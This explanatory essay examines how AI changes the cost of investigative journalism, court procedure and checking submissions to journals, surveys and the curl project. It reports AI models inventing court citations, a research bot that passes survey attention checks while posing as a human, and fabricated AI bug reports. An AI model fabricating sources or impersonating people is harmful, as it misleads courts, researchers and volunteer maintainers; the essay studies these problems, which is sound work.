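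On January 30, 2026, the US Justice Department announced the release of more than three million pages from its investigations of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Congress had ordered the release, so reporters did not need a leak. But the department withheld millions of files, according to CJR's *In DOJ's Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* (2026). Editors told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that the official search page was difficult to use. Until somebody builds a better search tool, a document in a disorganised release can be almost as hard to obtain as one that was withheld.

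The New York Times built several tools. According to DW, one copied every page of official search results into a spreadsheet linked to the source material, and reporters then examined each mention in context. An AI agent called the Epstein Files Engine answers reporters' questions and cites the documents. *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the newspaper's own account published by the Online Journalism Awards, reports that the agent produces leads in minutes and that journalists check every finding against the primary evidence.

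Even with these tools, about 24 Times journalists had reviewed only about 3% of the material after two weeks, according to The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files*. If that means 90,000 pages in ten working days, each journalist reviewed about 375 pages a day. Reviewing everything at that pace would take 8,000 days of work and cost $4.8 million at the $600 a day assumed earlier. The tools save money mainly by helping reporters choose which pages to read.

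Reporters therefore still need to know what to look for. The Times started with about 30 names and a set of questions from years of earlier reporting. The BBC's story that the former Prince Andrew appeared to have shared confidential documents with Epstein came from a listener who had searched the files for initials, shortened names and places.

A reporter who finds an email often still has to verify what it says, which can take a lot of work. Confirming that a meeting it mentions took place, for example, may require flight logs or other records. George Zornick of the Guardian warned that AI can misread context or overstate somebody's connection to Epstein, which could expose a newspaper to legal action. His team also has to trace screenshots from social media back to the original documents, because fakes are circulating alongside real ones.

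### When checking the results is enough

AI saves much more when a person can check its results quickly. BBC Eye, the BBC's investigations team, built a system called Haystack to study Russian nationalist groups. The Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* explains that Haystack collected 10,000 social media posts and made 55,000 assessments of them, such as whether a post described a raid on migrants.

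The journalists gave instructions at every stage, because a more automatic version was more likely to guess or stray from the task. They also got more precise leads when they limited the answers to "yes", "no" and "not sure". Haystack produced hundreds of leads, and team members reviewed the evidence for them by hand.

The team estimates that the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months, which is plausible. At two minutes a post, reading 10,000 posts takes 333 hours, or about 42 working days, and costs $25,000. Checking 300 leads at ten minutes each takes 50 hours and costs less than $4,000.

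Checking only the leads does not reveal what the system missed. This matters little to a reporter looking for examples, but it can distort a count. To correct the count, the team could read a few hundred randomly chosen posts, including ones the system had marked "no", and apply prediction-powered inference.

A reporter can avoid this problem by claiming only a minimum. Early in the war in Gaza, the New York Times used an AI model to compare satellite images from before and after bombing in areas Israel had designated as safe for civilians. Malachy Browne, who helped found the newspaper's visual investigations team, describes the project in Reuters Institute's *New York Times' Malachy Browne on the future of visual investigations*. The model found more than 500 craters consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. A reporter then checked every one, ruling out old craters and water towers. If the model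 missed any craters, the true number would be higher than the count. Browne says AI is worse at detecting complex shapes with inconsistent features.

ProPublica did something similar with text. It used AI to pick out cases of sexual misconduct from a large collection of disciplinary reports, and two reporters used licensing records to check each result.

AI can also fail at reading and preparing data. GIJN describes a newsroom that tried to digitise disclosure forms with generative AI, couldn't get reliable data, and went back to an ordinary program for extracting text from PDFs. AI can still save a lot of time on jobs it does well. IRE's *Inside The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit* (2025) describes Cheatsheet, a Times spreadsheet tool that lets reporters do analyses that used to take days of coding. It labels every AI-generated column so that reporters know to verify the contents.

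Police and prosecutors also have more recordings than they can listen to. A US Justice Department document quoted by This Week in Worcester covers the use of AI to transcribe phone calls in bulk. It advises that the transcripts need little or no correction if they are only used to find calls to review. This advice is sound for common words. If the software gets 85% of words right and a suspect mentions "warehouse" three times, it will miss all three only about 0.3% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. But it may misspell an unusual nickname every time, and a detective searching for that name would then miss the call.

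### What has become more expensive

Some investigators say evidence is getting harder to collect. In CJR's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, Alison Killing of the Financial Times recalls that reporters could often compare many videos of a single incident in Syria or Ukraine. In Gaza and Iran, she says, there was dramatically less material, partly because people have realised that video is dangerous to anyone planning to violate human rights. In April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East, which removed another way to check what had happened.

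Fakes add to the work even when investigators expose them. Hadi Al Khatib, founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war, says his team now disbelieves online material until it has collected information from different sources, which it did not have to do when it began in 2011. Henk van Ess, who builds verification tools, worries most about real photographs with a small change, such as a different badge on a soldier's uniform. The badge might be the only evidence of which army was responsible.

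In the same article, Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian says she began investigating with little more than a laptop and a phone but now needs very expensive software. But GIJN reports that medium-resolution satellite images are usually free, and advises that a newsroom can begin visual investigations without a six-figure budget. Both views could be right, because a free image may show that a building has disappeared but lack the detail to identify the weapon.

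Much of the remaining footage is in closed groups on Telegram and similar services. Robert Trafford of Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs violent events, says his team can enter some of these groups only because people already trust it. ProPublica's reporters likewise relied on sources in federal agencies whom they had spent years getting to know. Officials have also become harder to reach. Poynter (2026) reports that the Trump administration has restricted journalists' access to the White House and the Pentagon, and has investigated news outlets and individual reporters.

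### Does cheaper search just move the bottleneck?

*AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, argues that investigations differ too much from one another for large productivity gains or economies of scale. It also cites the Panama Papers, a leak of millions of documents about offshore companies. That investigation took more than a year even though reporters had software to read scanned pages and search the whole collection.

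Suppose that reading documents accounts for 40% of the cost of a $216,500 investigation like "Losing Track", and that AI cuts the cost of reading by 90%. The total falls by 36%, to about $139,000. Making the reading free would save only another 4% of the original cost.

Better search can also create more work. If it finds 100 promising emails instead of 20, and each takes two days to corroborate, corroborating them all takes 200 days instead of 40. Editors would presumably follow up only the best leads, so the newsroom might publish better stories without spending less.

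The argument fits the Epstein files much better than the Gaza craters. An email about a meeting is only a lead, whereas a clear satellite image is direct evidence of a crater. A trained person can probably check the image in minutes. Cheap search should therefore help most with counting things and least with accusing a particular person.

AI may also make some corroboration cheaper, since checking an email against public flight logs is a kind of search. But a flight log can show only that a man landed in the right city on the right day. To learn whether he went to a meeting there, a reporter usually has to ask someone who attended, and that person may have reasons not to answer.

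## What does a legal determination cost, and does AI lower the price?

A person who attended a secret meeting can refuse to talk to a reporter, but a court can order them to answer questions under oath. It can also enforce its decision against people who don't accept it. To use these powers, a court must follow procedures that a reporter can skip, and each one adds to the cost.

A homeowner sues a builder for $40,000, claiming that his bad work made her roof leak. The court first makes sure that the builder has notice, meaning that he knows what she claims and has time to prepare. At the hearing, each side presents evidence and questions the other side's witnesses. The judge decides and usually gives reasons, and the loser can ask a higher court to look for mistakes. After that the decision is final. The homeowner can collect her money if she won, and neither side can ordinarily bring the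 same dispute again.

Most of these steps help the court get the facts right. The builder may know, for example, that a storm tore off some tiles, and written reasons let the higher court see where the judge went wrong. Finality doesn't make decisions more accurate. A scientific claim stays open because anyone can repeat the study, but a court eventually stops reconsidering a case and leaves a few wrong decisions in place so that people can act on the outcome, such as by repairing the roof.

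### How sure does a court need to be?

In 1973 the American legal scholar Richard Posner proposed that legal procedure should minimise the sum of the harm from wrong decisions and the expense of deciding.

The harm from wrong decisions determines the standard of proof. Let p be the probability that the claim against a defendant is true, F the harm of wrongly finding against the defendant, and M the harm of wrongly letting the defendant off. If the court finds against the defendant, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. If it rejects the claim, the expected harm is p × M. Finding against the defendant does less harm when

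(1 − p) × F < p × M

which is the same as

p > F/(F + M)

In a dispute about money, the two errors are usually about equally bad, so the threshold is 50%, which matches the normal civil standard that a claim must be more likely true than not. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 90%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 91%. Courts generally refuse to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt".

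A higher threshold takes more evidence to reach. By Bayes' rule, a claim that starts at 10% needs its odds multiplied by 9 to reach 50% and by 81 to reach 90%. If each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 5, it takes two pieces to reach the civil threshold and three to reach the criminal one.

The cost of evidence limits how much of it is worth collecting. Suppose a wrong decision about the roof does harm equal to the sum in dispute, and a judge who sees only photographs and invoices would be right 60% of the time. An engineer's report costs $6,000 and raises this to 85%. In the $40,000 dispute, the report prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so it is worth buying. In a $10,000 dispute, it prevents only $2,500. The report is worth its cost only when more than $24,000 is in dispute, which is one reason courts use simpler procedures for small claims.

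If AI cut the price of the engineer's report to $2,000, the report would be worth buying in any dispute over more than $8,000. People might then spend more on engineers' reports in total and get more accurate decisions.

### Can rights be part of the sum?

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that convicting an innocent person does a moral harm beyond the suffering it causes. On his view, people have rights that a court must respect even when ignoring them would lower the total cost. An economist can answer by making F larger, but this only raises the threshold and doesn't explain why an innocent prisoner has a complaint against a court that followed the best possible policy.

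The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave an example in which the formula gives a result almost nobody thinks a court should allow. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and nobody knows which. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, so under the formula the organiser should win a case against every one of them, including the 499 who paid.

The economic account can be defended fairly well. If a court would rule against spectators whether or not they had paid, nobody would have a reason to pay. The organiser could also have avoided the problem cheaply by handing out tickets. Once these effects are counted, the economic calculation also favours ruling against the organiser.

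The right to a hearing is harder to explain this way. A defendant is entitled to speak even when the evidence is overwhelming and nothing he says is likely to change the result. People seem to trust courts that listen partly because they think a defendant is owed a hearing, so this trust depends on the right and doesn't fully explain it. If that is correct, a program that predicted verdicts with 99% accuracy could not replace the hearing, however little it cost.

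### Reading the documents

Lawyers' time makes up most of the cost of a civil case. In 2013 the National Center for State Courts, an American research organisation, estimated the median cost of litigating a case through trial at about $43,000 for a car accident, $91,000 for a contract dispute and $122,000 for professional malpractice. Prices have risen since then. The homeowner could easily spend more than the $40,000 she hopes to win, so she would probably settle, which would end the dispute without establishing who was right.

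In American cases each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so someone has to read through a company's files to find them. RAND, a research institute, reported in 2012 that this reading accounted for about 73% of what eight large companies spent on responding to requests for electronic documents.

Computers were already good at document review before language models. In 2011, Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared computer-assisted review with review by people alone. The most important measure here is recall, the share of relevant documents that a review finds. Computer-assisted review averaged 77%, compared with 59% for people. Of the documents it selected, 85% were relevant, compared with 32% of those people selected. Reviewers using the software had to read only about 2% of the documents.

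For example, suppose a company has 500,000 documents. At 50 an hour, people would need 10,000 hours to read them all, which would cost $750,000 at the $600 a day assumed earlier. If an AI model reads them for 2 cents each, that costs $10,000. It marks 40,000 as relevant, and people read those for $60,000 and confirm 32,000. They then read 1,500 chosen at random from the 460,000 that the model rejected, for about $2,000, and find 15 relevant ones. That is 1%, so the model probably missed about 4,600 relevant documents, and recall is 32,000 out of 36,600, or 87%. Allowing for chance in the small sample, recall could be from about 81% to 93%. The whole review costs about $72,000, roughly a tenth as much as reading everything.

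The random sample matters because the company doing the search would often prefer not to find the most damaging documents, and the other side cannot see what the model rejected. Without the sample, the other side would have to rely on the company's honesty. An opponent who knows that review is cheap may also ask for more documents, which would reduce the saving.

### An AI arbitrator

People can avoid court by agreeing to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker issues an award that courts will enforce. The loser usually has very limited grounds for appeal, so arbitration reaches a final result sooner than a trial but corrects fewer mistakes.

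In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) began offering an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents without a hearing, if both parties agree to use it. The system first summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy. A human arbitrator then reviews the system's proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and authorises the award (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples.

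The projected saving is about 35%. A year later, the association does not seem to have published a measured saving, or figures on how often arbitrators change the system's proposals. Even if the arbitrator's fee does fall by 35%, the saving on the whole dispute will be smaller, because the parties also pay lawyers. If each side spends $10,000 on its lawyer and the arbitrator costs $4,000, the cut saves $1,400 out of $24,000, or about 6%.

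Cases that can be decided from documents alone are among the cheapest, since nobody has to question a witness. But documents may not help if a homeowner says the builder promised a ten-year guarantee over the phone and the builder denies it.

The most important thing to measure is probably whether the human review catches mistakes. Research teams that used ChatGPT to check economics papers found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without it, and an arbitrator who starts from a well-written draft might also look less closely. A system trained on past awards learns any mistakes that arbitrators usually make. The association could test the review by giving the same files to arbitrators with and without the draft. It would need at least two arbitrators working alone on each file, because experienced arbitrators sometimes disagree.

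### Invented cases

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and AI models sometimes invent decisions that don't exist. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief written with ChatGPT that cited at least six of them. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyers supplied some that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

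*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the French researcher Damien Charlotin, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fake citations that no court noticed.

The count rose from 712 at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). About 90% of the decisions in the earlier count were from 2025. Vaquill, which sells legal AI tools, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed in October were American. Charlotin says American court records are easier to search, so the high American share doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless. A separate British list had reached 100 suspected and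 confirmed cases by late October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

The problem may now be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall may be due to a delay in finding cases. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, over 200 more than the count at the end of 2025. Many older decisions therefore seem to have reached the database months late. If late additions raise the third-quarter figure by 23%, it will match the first quarter's. But the database grew by about five cases a day between mid-May and 10 October and about three and a half a day from then to late November, which suggests a real decline.

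Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, and the total is small next to the number of documents that courts receive. But each case takes up the time of a judge and an opponent who did nothing wrong, and judges have complained that dealing with them distracts from the real dispute.

Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, though more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). People who represent themselves often use AI because they can't afford a lawyer. AI's largest effect on the price of justice may be that the homeowner can now write a competent claim for almost nothing, and so can somebody whose claim has no merit. In both cases the opponent has to answer the claim and a judge has to read it.

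### Real cases, wrongly described

An invented case is easy to catch because published decisions are indexed. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free tool that checks citations against the more than 18 million in its collection and flags those that aren't there. If the collection holds 98% of the real decisions that lawyers cite, a failed search is 50 times as likely for an invented case as for a real one. A failed search would then raise the chance that a case is invented from 1% to 34%. A second failed search in a different collection would raise it to about 96%, if the two collections had unrelated gaps. Both searches together take less than a minute.

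A lookup can't show whether a real case supports the argument, so somebody has to read the case. Checking a brief with 30 citations might take ten hours, at 20 minutes per citation. That costs $750 at the rate assumed earlier and several times more at the rates many lawyers charge.

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that some quotations in his filing did not exist. He corrected the filing by removing the quotation marks, but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI committee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

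Some mistakes are still harder to find. Hicks cites tests by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Reading the cited cases would not reveal either mistake, because a reviewer would have to know the client's position to notice it.

Fines probably do more to prevent invented cases than misdescribed ones. Looking up 30 citations costs a few dollars of a lawyer's time, and the opponent can easily do the same, so skipping the lookup isn't worth the risk. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Catching misdescribed cases requires reading them. If that costs $750 and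 a lawyer who skips it has a 10% chance of a $2,500 fine, the expected fine is only $250, though damage to the lawyer's reputation may make up the difference.

AI could do a first reading of the cases cited in a brief cheaply, but it may not be reliable enough. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, even though these tools retrieve real documents before answering. Newer models are probably better. A lawyer should still avoid checking a brief with the model that wrote it, because the model may misread a case the same way twice.

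### When the evidence comes from AI

Courts also have to decide how to handle AI output offered as evidence. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert witnesses to show that their methods are reliable, including any AI tools they relied on. The rule doesn't cover witnesses who are not experts, so an employee who doesn't know how a facial recognition program works might run it and testify that it matched the defendant.

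The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 that would close this gap by holding such output to the same standards as an expert's opinion. According to the law firm Proskauer, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

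A few commenters argued that there was no problem yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that courts were already admitting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and would normally have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. In exceptional circumstances, the party could instead offer other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

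The exception could greatly reduce the cost, because a party has to pay an expert again in every trial, whereas one good validation study could serve hundreds. If 1,000 cases used a $500,000 study, each case's share would be $500. But the committee also asks in its draft note whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, so a study on clear passport photographs might not help with a blurred picture from a car park.

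The law professor Jeffrey Bellin prefers to apply the rule against hearsay, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them, to statements by AI. He argues that no rule now squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). If the definition of hearsay included AI statements, as he proposes, the existing exceptions for statements that deserve to be heard would also apply to them.

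The committee had already considered hearsay and thought it a poor fit. Courts exclude hearsay mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the absent speaker, and the usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court. Nobody can cross-examine an AI system in that way. Bellin's approach would still give judges a familiar reason to keep out the officer's testimony, while Rule 707 would deal better with a thoroughly tested program. The two proposals could probably work together.

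### Who pays to prove a recording is real

Under Rule 901, a party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine. Testimony from a witness who recognises the voice is usually enough. This low standard worked well when fakes were difficult to make, but a witness can now honestly mistake an AI clone for the real voice.

The committee has drafted a two-step Rule 901(c) for such disputes. First, the party who says the recording is an AI fake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then must the other party show that the recording is more likely than not genuine. At that point, a witness who recognises the voice will ordinarily no longer be enough.

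The first step makes it harder to exploit the liar's dividend in court, since merely calling evidence a deepfake would not oblige the other side to hire an examiner. Courts already provide some of this protection. The committee cites a case in which a federal court reversed a judgment for the defendant because defence lawyers had claimed, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

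How much evidence the first step takes will depend on how likely the judge thinks it is, at the outset, that the recording is fake. If the judge starts at 1%, one flag from a detector that is right 95% of the time raises the chance to only 16%, which should not be enough on its own. If the judge thinks one in ten disputed recordings is fake, the same flag raises the chance to 68%.

Neither rule is close to taking effect. In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish the new Rule 707 for comment and to consult technology experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the two rules are needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that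 officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario has moved further. Its Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text of rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in November 2026, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

The American committee is holding off on Rule 901(c) because it has seen few cases. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The survey is good evidence that lawyers rarely raise such challenges, but much weaker evidence that fakes are rare, because a judge would not know about a fake that nobody challenged. The committee intends to keep a finished draft in reserve, since writing a rule from scratch would take years.

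## How cheap has fabrication become, and what does it cost those who must check?

A lawyer who cites an invented case saves an afternoon's research, but the judge and the opposing lawyer then have to look for a decision that doesn't exist. Scientific journals, survey companies and software projects have a similar problem, because they accept submissions from almost anyone and must then work out which to believe. AI has made it very easy to produce a serious-looking submission, but a few people, many of them volunteers, still do much of the checking.

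### When effort was a filter

In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. This claim, now known as Brandolini's law, was more a joke than a measurement, but it describes bare assertions well. It takes a minute to make up a claim that airports charge £10 to use the toilets, but Full Fact has to contact the airports to check it.

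The law doesn't fit longer work well, because faking a plausible research paper used to take weeks, while a referee could read it in a day. Ma describes authorship as a costly signal of seriousness, which let peer review rely on a few unpaid referees.

If a university pays $2,000 for each publication and a fake paper has a 20% chance of getting into a journal, the expected reward for writing one is $400. Three weeks' work costs $9,000 at the $600 a day assumed earlier, so the fake isn't worth writing. If AI reduces the work to half a day, the fake costs $300 and is worth trying. Honest researchers save time too, but the lower cost also brings in people who had no reason to write a paper before.

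Ma doubts that better AI will fix this on its own. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems even as the best ones improve. Better generation also lets one person produce many more papers, while someone still has to apply any improved check to each paper separately.

### Papers, references and reviews

Paper mills are companies that write papers to order or sell places on author lists. In 2022 the journal *Science* reported that a Russian site was selling authorship for up to $5,000 a paper. That price includes getting the paper into a journal, whereas AI has mainly cut the cost of writing it. In 2024 the developers of The AI Scientist reported that their system could produce a complete machine learning paper for less than $15. Ma notes that a paper by the system's successor scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a leading AI conference.

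A paper mill can use real data. Suchak and colleagues (*PLOS Biology*, 2025) counted papers that linked a single factor to a disease using NHANES, an American health survey whose data anyone can download. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in 2024 by early October, and suspected that AI was helping people mass-produce them. Someone who tests 100 factors unrelated to a disease will get about five significant results by chance, and AI can write up each one. Rerunning the analysis would reproduce the published numbers, so a checker needs new data or a list of the 95 unpublished tests to expose the paper.

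Invented references are much easier to catch. According to the news site ChatAI, a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers found a fabricated reference in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. Looking up a reference takes seconds, so fabricated ones survive mainly because nobody checks them.

Referees use AI too. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference. GPT-5.5 can comment on a paper for about 30 cents, while a referee who spends half a day reading it gives up $300 of working time. Even if the AI review is accurate, the editor mistakes it for an independent expert's opinion. If two referees used the same model, she may have the same opinion twice. At the 21% rate, if each paper had four reviews and the AI reviews were spread at random, about a fifth of papers would have at least two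 of them.

In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, began requiring review articles to pass peer review elsewhere first. The Decoder reported that other subjects might adopt the rule if they saw similar waves of AI-generated papers. In 2026 arXiv announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI content. Critics in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that arXiv could apply the policy at scale.

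On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, then a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. The cap affects only people who were submitting more than two papers a month, and they can have a co-author submit the third. One month is a weak test of the cap, since submissions might have risen faster without it. At five minutes a paper, screening October's submissions would take about 3,500 hours, or 440 eight-hour days.

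### Bots that answer surveys

A bot can pose as a person in an online survey to collect the reward or change the result. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built such a bot to test the usual defences. It keeps a consistent persona, remembers its earlier answers and writes in a style that suits its supposed education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, the simple questions researchers add to catch careless or automated answers.

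Faking a survey response cost about 5 cents, and a person might earn $1.50 for completing a survey, so a cheat could keep nearly all of the payment. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses, costing at most about $2.60, would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American election.

Passing an attention check can now slightly lower the odds that a respondent is human. This happens if, for example, one person in ten fails the check and a bot almost never does.

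Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate their case and conflate different risks. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which recruits online respondents, and another used to advise it. Their objection still matters, because Westwood's test shows what a bot can do but doesn't measure how many respondents in paid panels are bots. A cheat also needs an account on the panel, and identity document checks make each account more expensive.

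### When is an open channel worth running?

Checking security reports can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take $128,000 worth of engineers' time. Contrast sells security products, so it has a reason to choose a striking case, but the arithmetic is simple.

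| Item | Cost to produce with AI | Cost to check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news article, checked by an AI agent | 0.1 cent | 20 cents | 200 |
| Security finding, checked by an engineer | 9 cents | $36 | 400 |
| Peer review, checked by reading the paper for half a day | 30 cents | $300 | 1,000 |

A high ratio doesn't by itself make a channel useless. Let V be the value of a true item, c the cost of checking any item, and s the share of items that are true. Checking one item costs c and yields V with probability s, so the channel is worth running when

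s × V > c

which is the same as

s > c/V

If a true item is worth $500 and a check costs $50, each true item covers the cost of checking itself and nine false ones, so the channel is worth running until 90% of the items are false. If a check costs $5, each true item covers itself and 99 false ones, and the limit rises to 99%. So if a channel is at the 90% limit and AI multiplies the fakes by eleven, checking has to become about ten times cheaper for the channel to remain worth running.

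The rule assumes that checks never go wrong. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study AI systems that generate ideas, verify them and retrain on whatever passes. They find that the tolerable false positive rate falls as new true items become rarer. Suppose a check accepts 90% of true items. If 10% of the generated items are true, most accepted items will be true as long as the check accepts fewer than 10% of the false ones. If only 1% are true, it must accept fewer than about 0.9% of the false ones.

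### What happened to curl

The curl project makes free software that transfers data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg founded the project and still leads it. From 2019 curl ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security vulnerabilities. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each.

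In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about 20% of that year's reports to curl were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports were genuine vulnerabilities. One fake report he later showed to an audience named a function that didn't exist and included a made-up debugging session. About two reports arrived each week, and each occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours. Some of those people could spare only three hours a week for curl.

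The bounty made this worse. If 5% of reports earn $1,100, a report has an expected reward of $55, which is too little for a skilled person's day of work but plenty for a few minutes with a chatbot. Stenberg thought many senders believed they were helping, so he wasn't sure that removing the money would stop them, but he ended the rewards on January 31, 2026 (*The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026)). He also moved the reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub, where curl's code is kept. *curl security moves again* (2026) called the move to GitHub a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

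Then the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos*, an April 2026 post, Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the confirmed share had recovered to 15% or 16%. Ending the bounty may have helped, but people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, so better AI models probably explain much of the change.

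Valid reports have risen greatly. By November 2026 curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, as many as the bounty had paid for in its first six years. Some came from organised work by the company Aisle. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) credits its AI tools and engineers with 35 published vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or individual has found in curl.

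Better reports also take more work, because they describe real problems, and somebody has to understand them, decide how serious they are, write fixes and publish explanations. Stenberg now estimates that each report takes hours to days. In *curl up 2026 summary* (May 2026), he wrote that he spent almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his hours.

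The c/V rule gives a rough comparison. Checking a report in 2025 might have taken three and a half person-hours, or about $260. With 5% of reports genuine, the project spent about $5,200 per vulnerability. If a report now takes one person a full day and 15% are genuine, the project spends $4,000 per vulnerability and also learns about many ordinary bugs. The channel is therefore probably better value than it was, but the weekly work has grown from about seven hours to more than 50. The rule does not account for the limited number of people who can do that work.

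In July 2026, curl's maintainers refused vulnerability reports for the whole month. Stenberg described immediate relief and no emergencies, though he couldn't rule out that attackers had gained something. The October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one rated high severity. Later that month Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described getting about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days after it. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explained that over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity.

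*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined almost 121,000 bug reports filed with 101 open-source projects from the start of 2024 until September 2026. The share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Among AI-involved reports that got a clear verdict, the valid share rose by about 4.9 percentage points a quarter. Reports were more often valid when AI had helped to reproduce or diagnose the bug, but not when it had only helped with the writing. Maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated reproducers (steps or programs that trigger the bug), compared with 5.1% of others.

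Those figures rely on signs of AI use in the public discussion, so they miss people who used it without leaving such signs. Judging by style and length, Stenberg (2026) says in *ignore the slop* that every one of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI.

### Will checking become more expensive?

The economic model by Catalini and colleagues predicts that checking will increasingly limit what people can safely do with AI. It compares two costs for each task:

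cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

Doubling the computing power halves the first cost. The second, the cost of verification, depends on people, and it doesn't necessarily fall as they gain experience, because experienced people also charge more. Suppose one expert checks a piece of work in ten hours at $75 an hour, for a total of $750. Another with twice the experience needs only five hours but charges $200 an hour, for a total of $1,000. In the model, verification becomes more expensive when wages rise faster than experts speed up.

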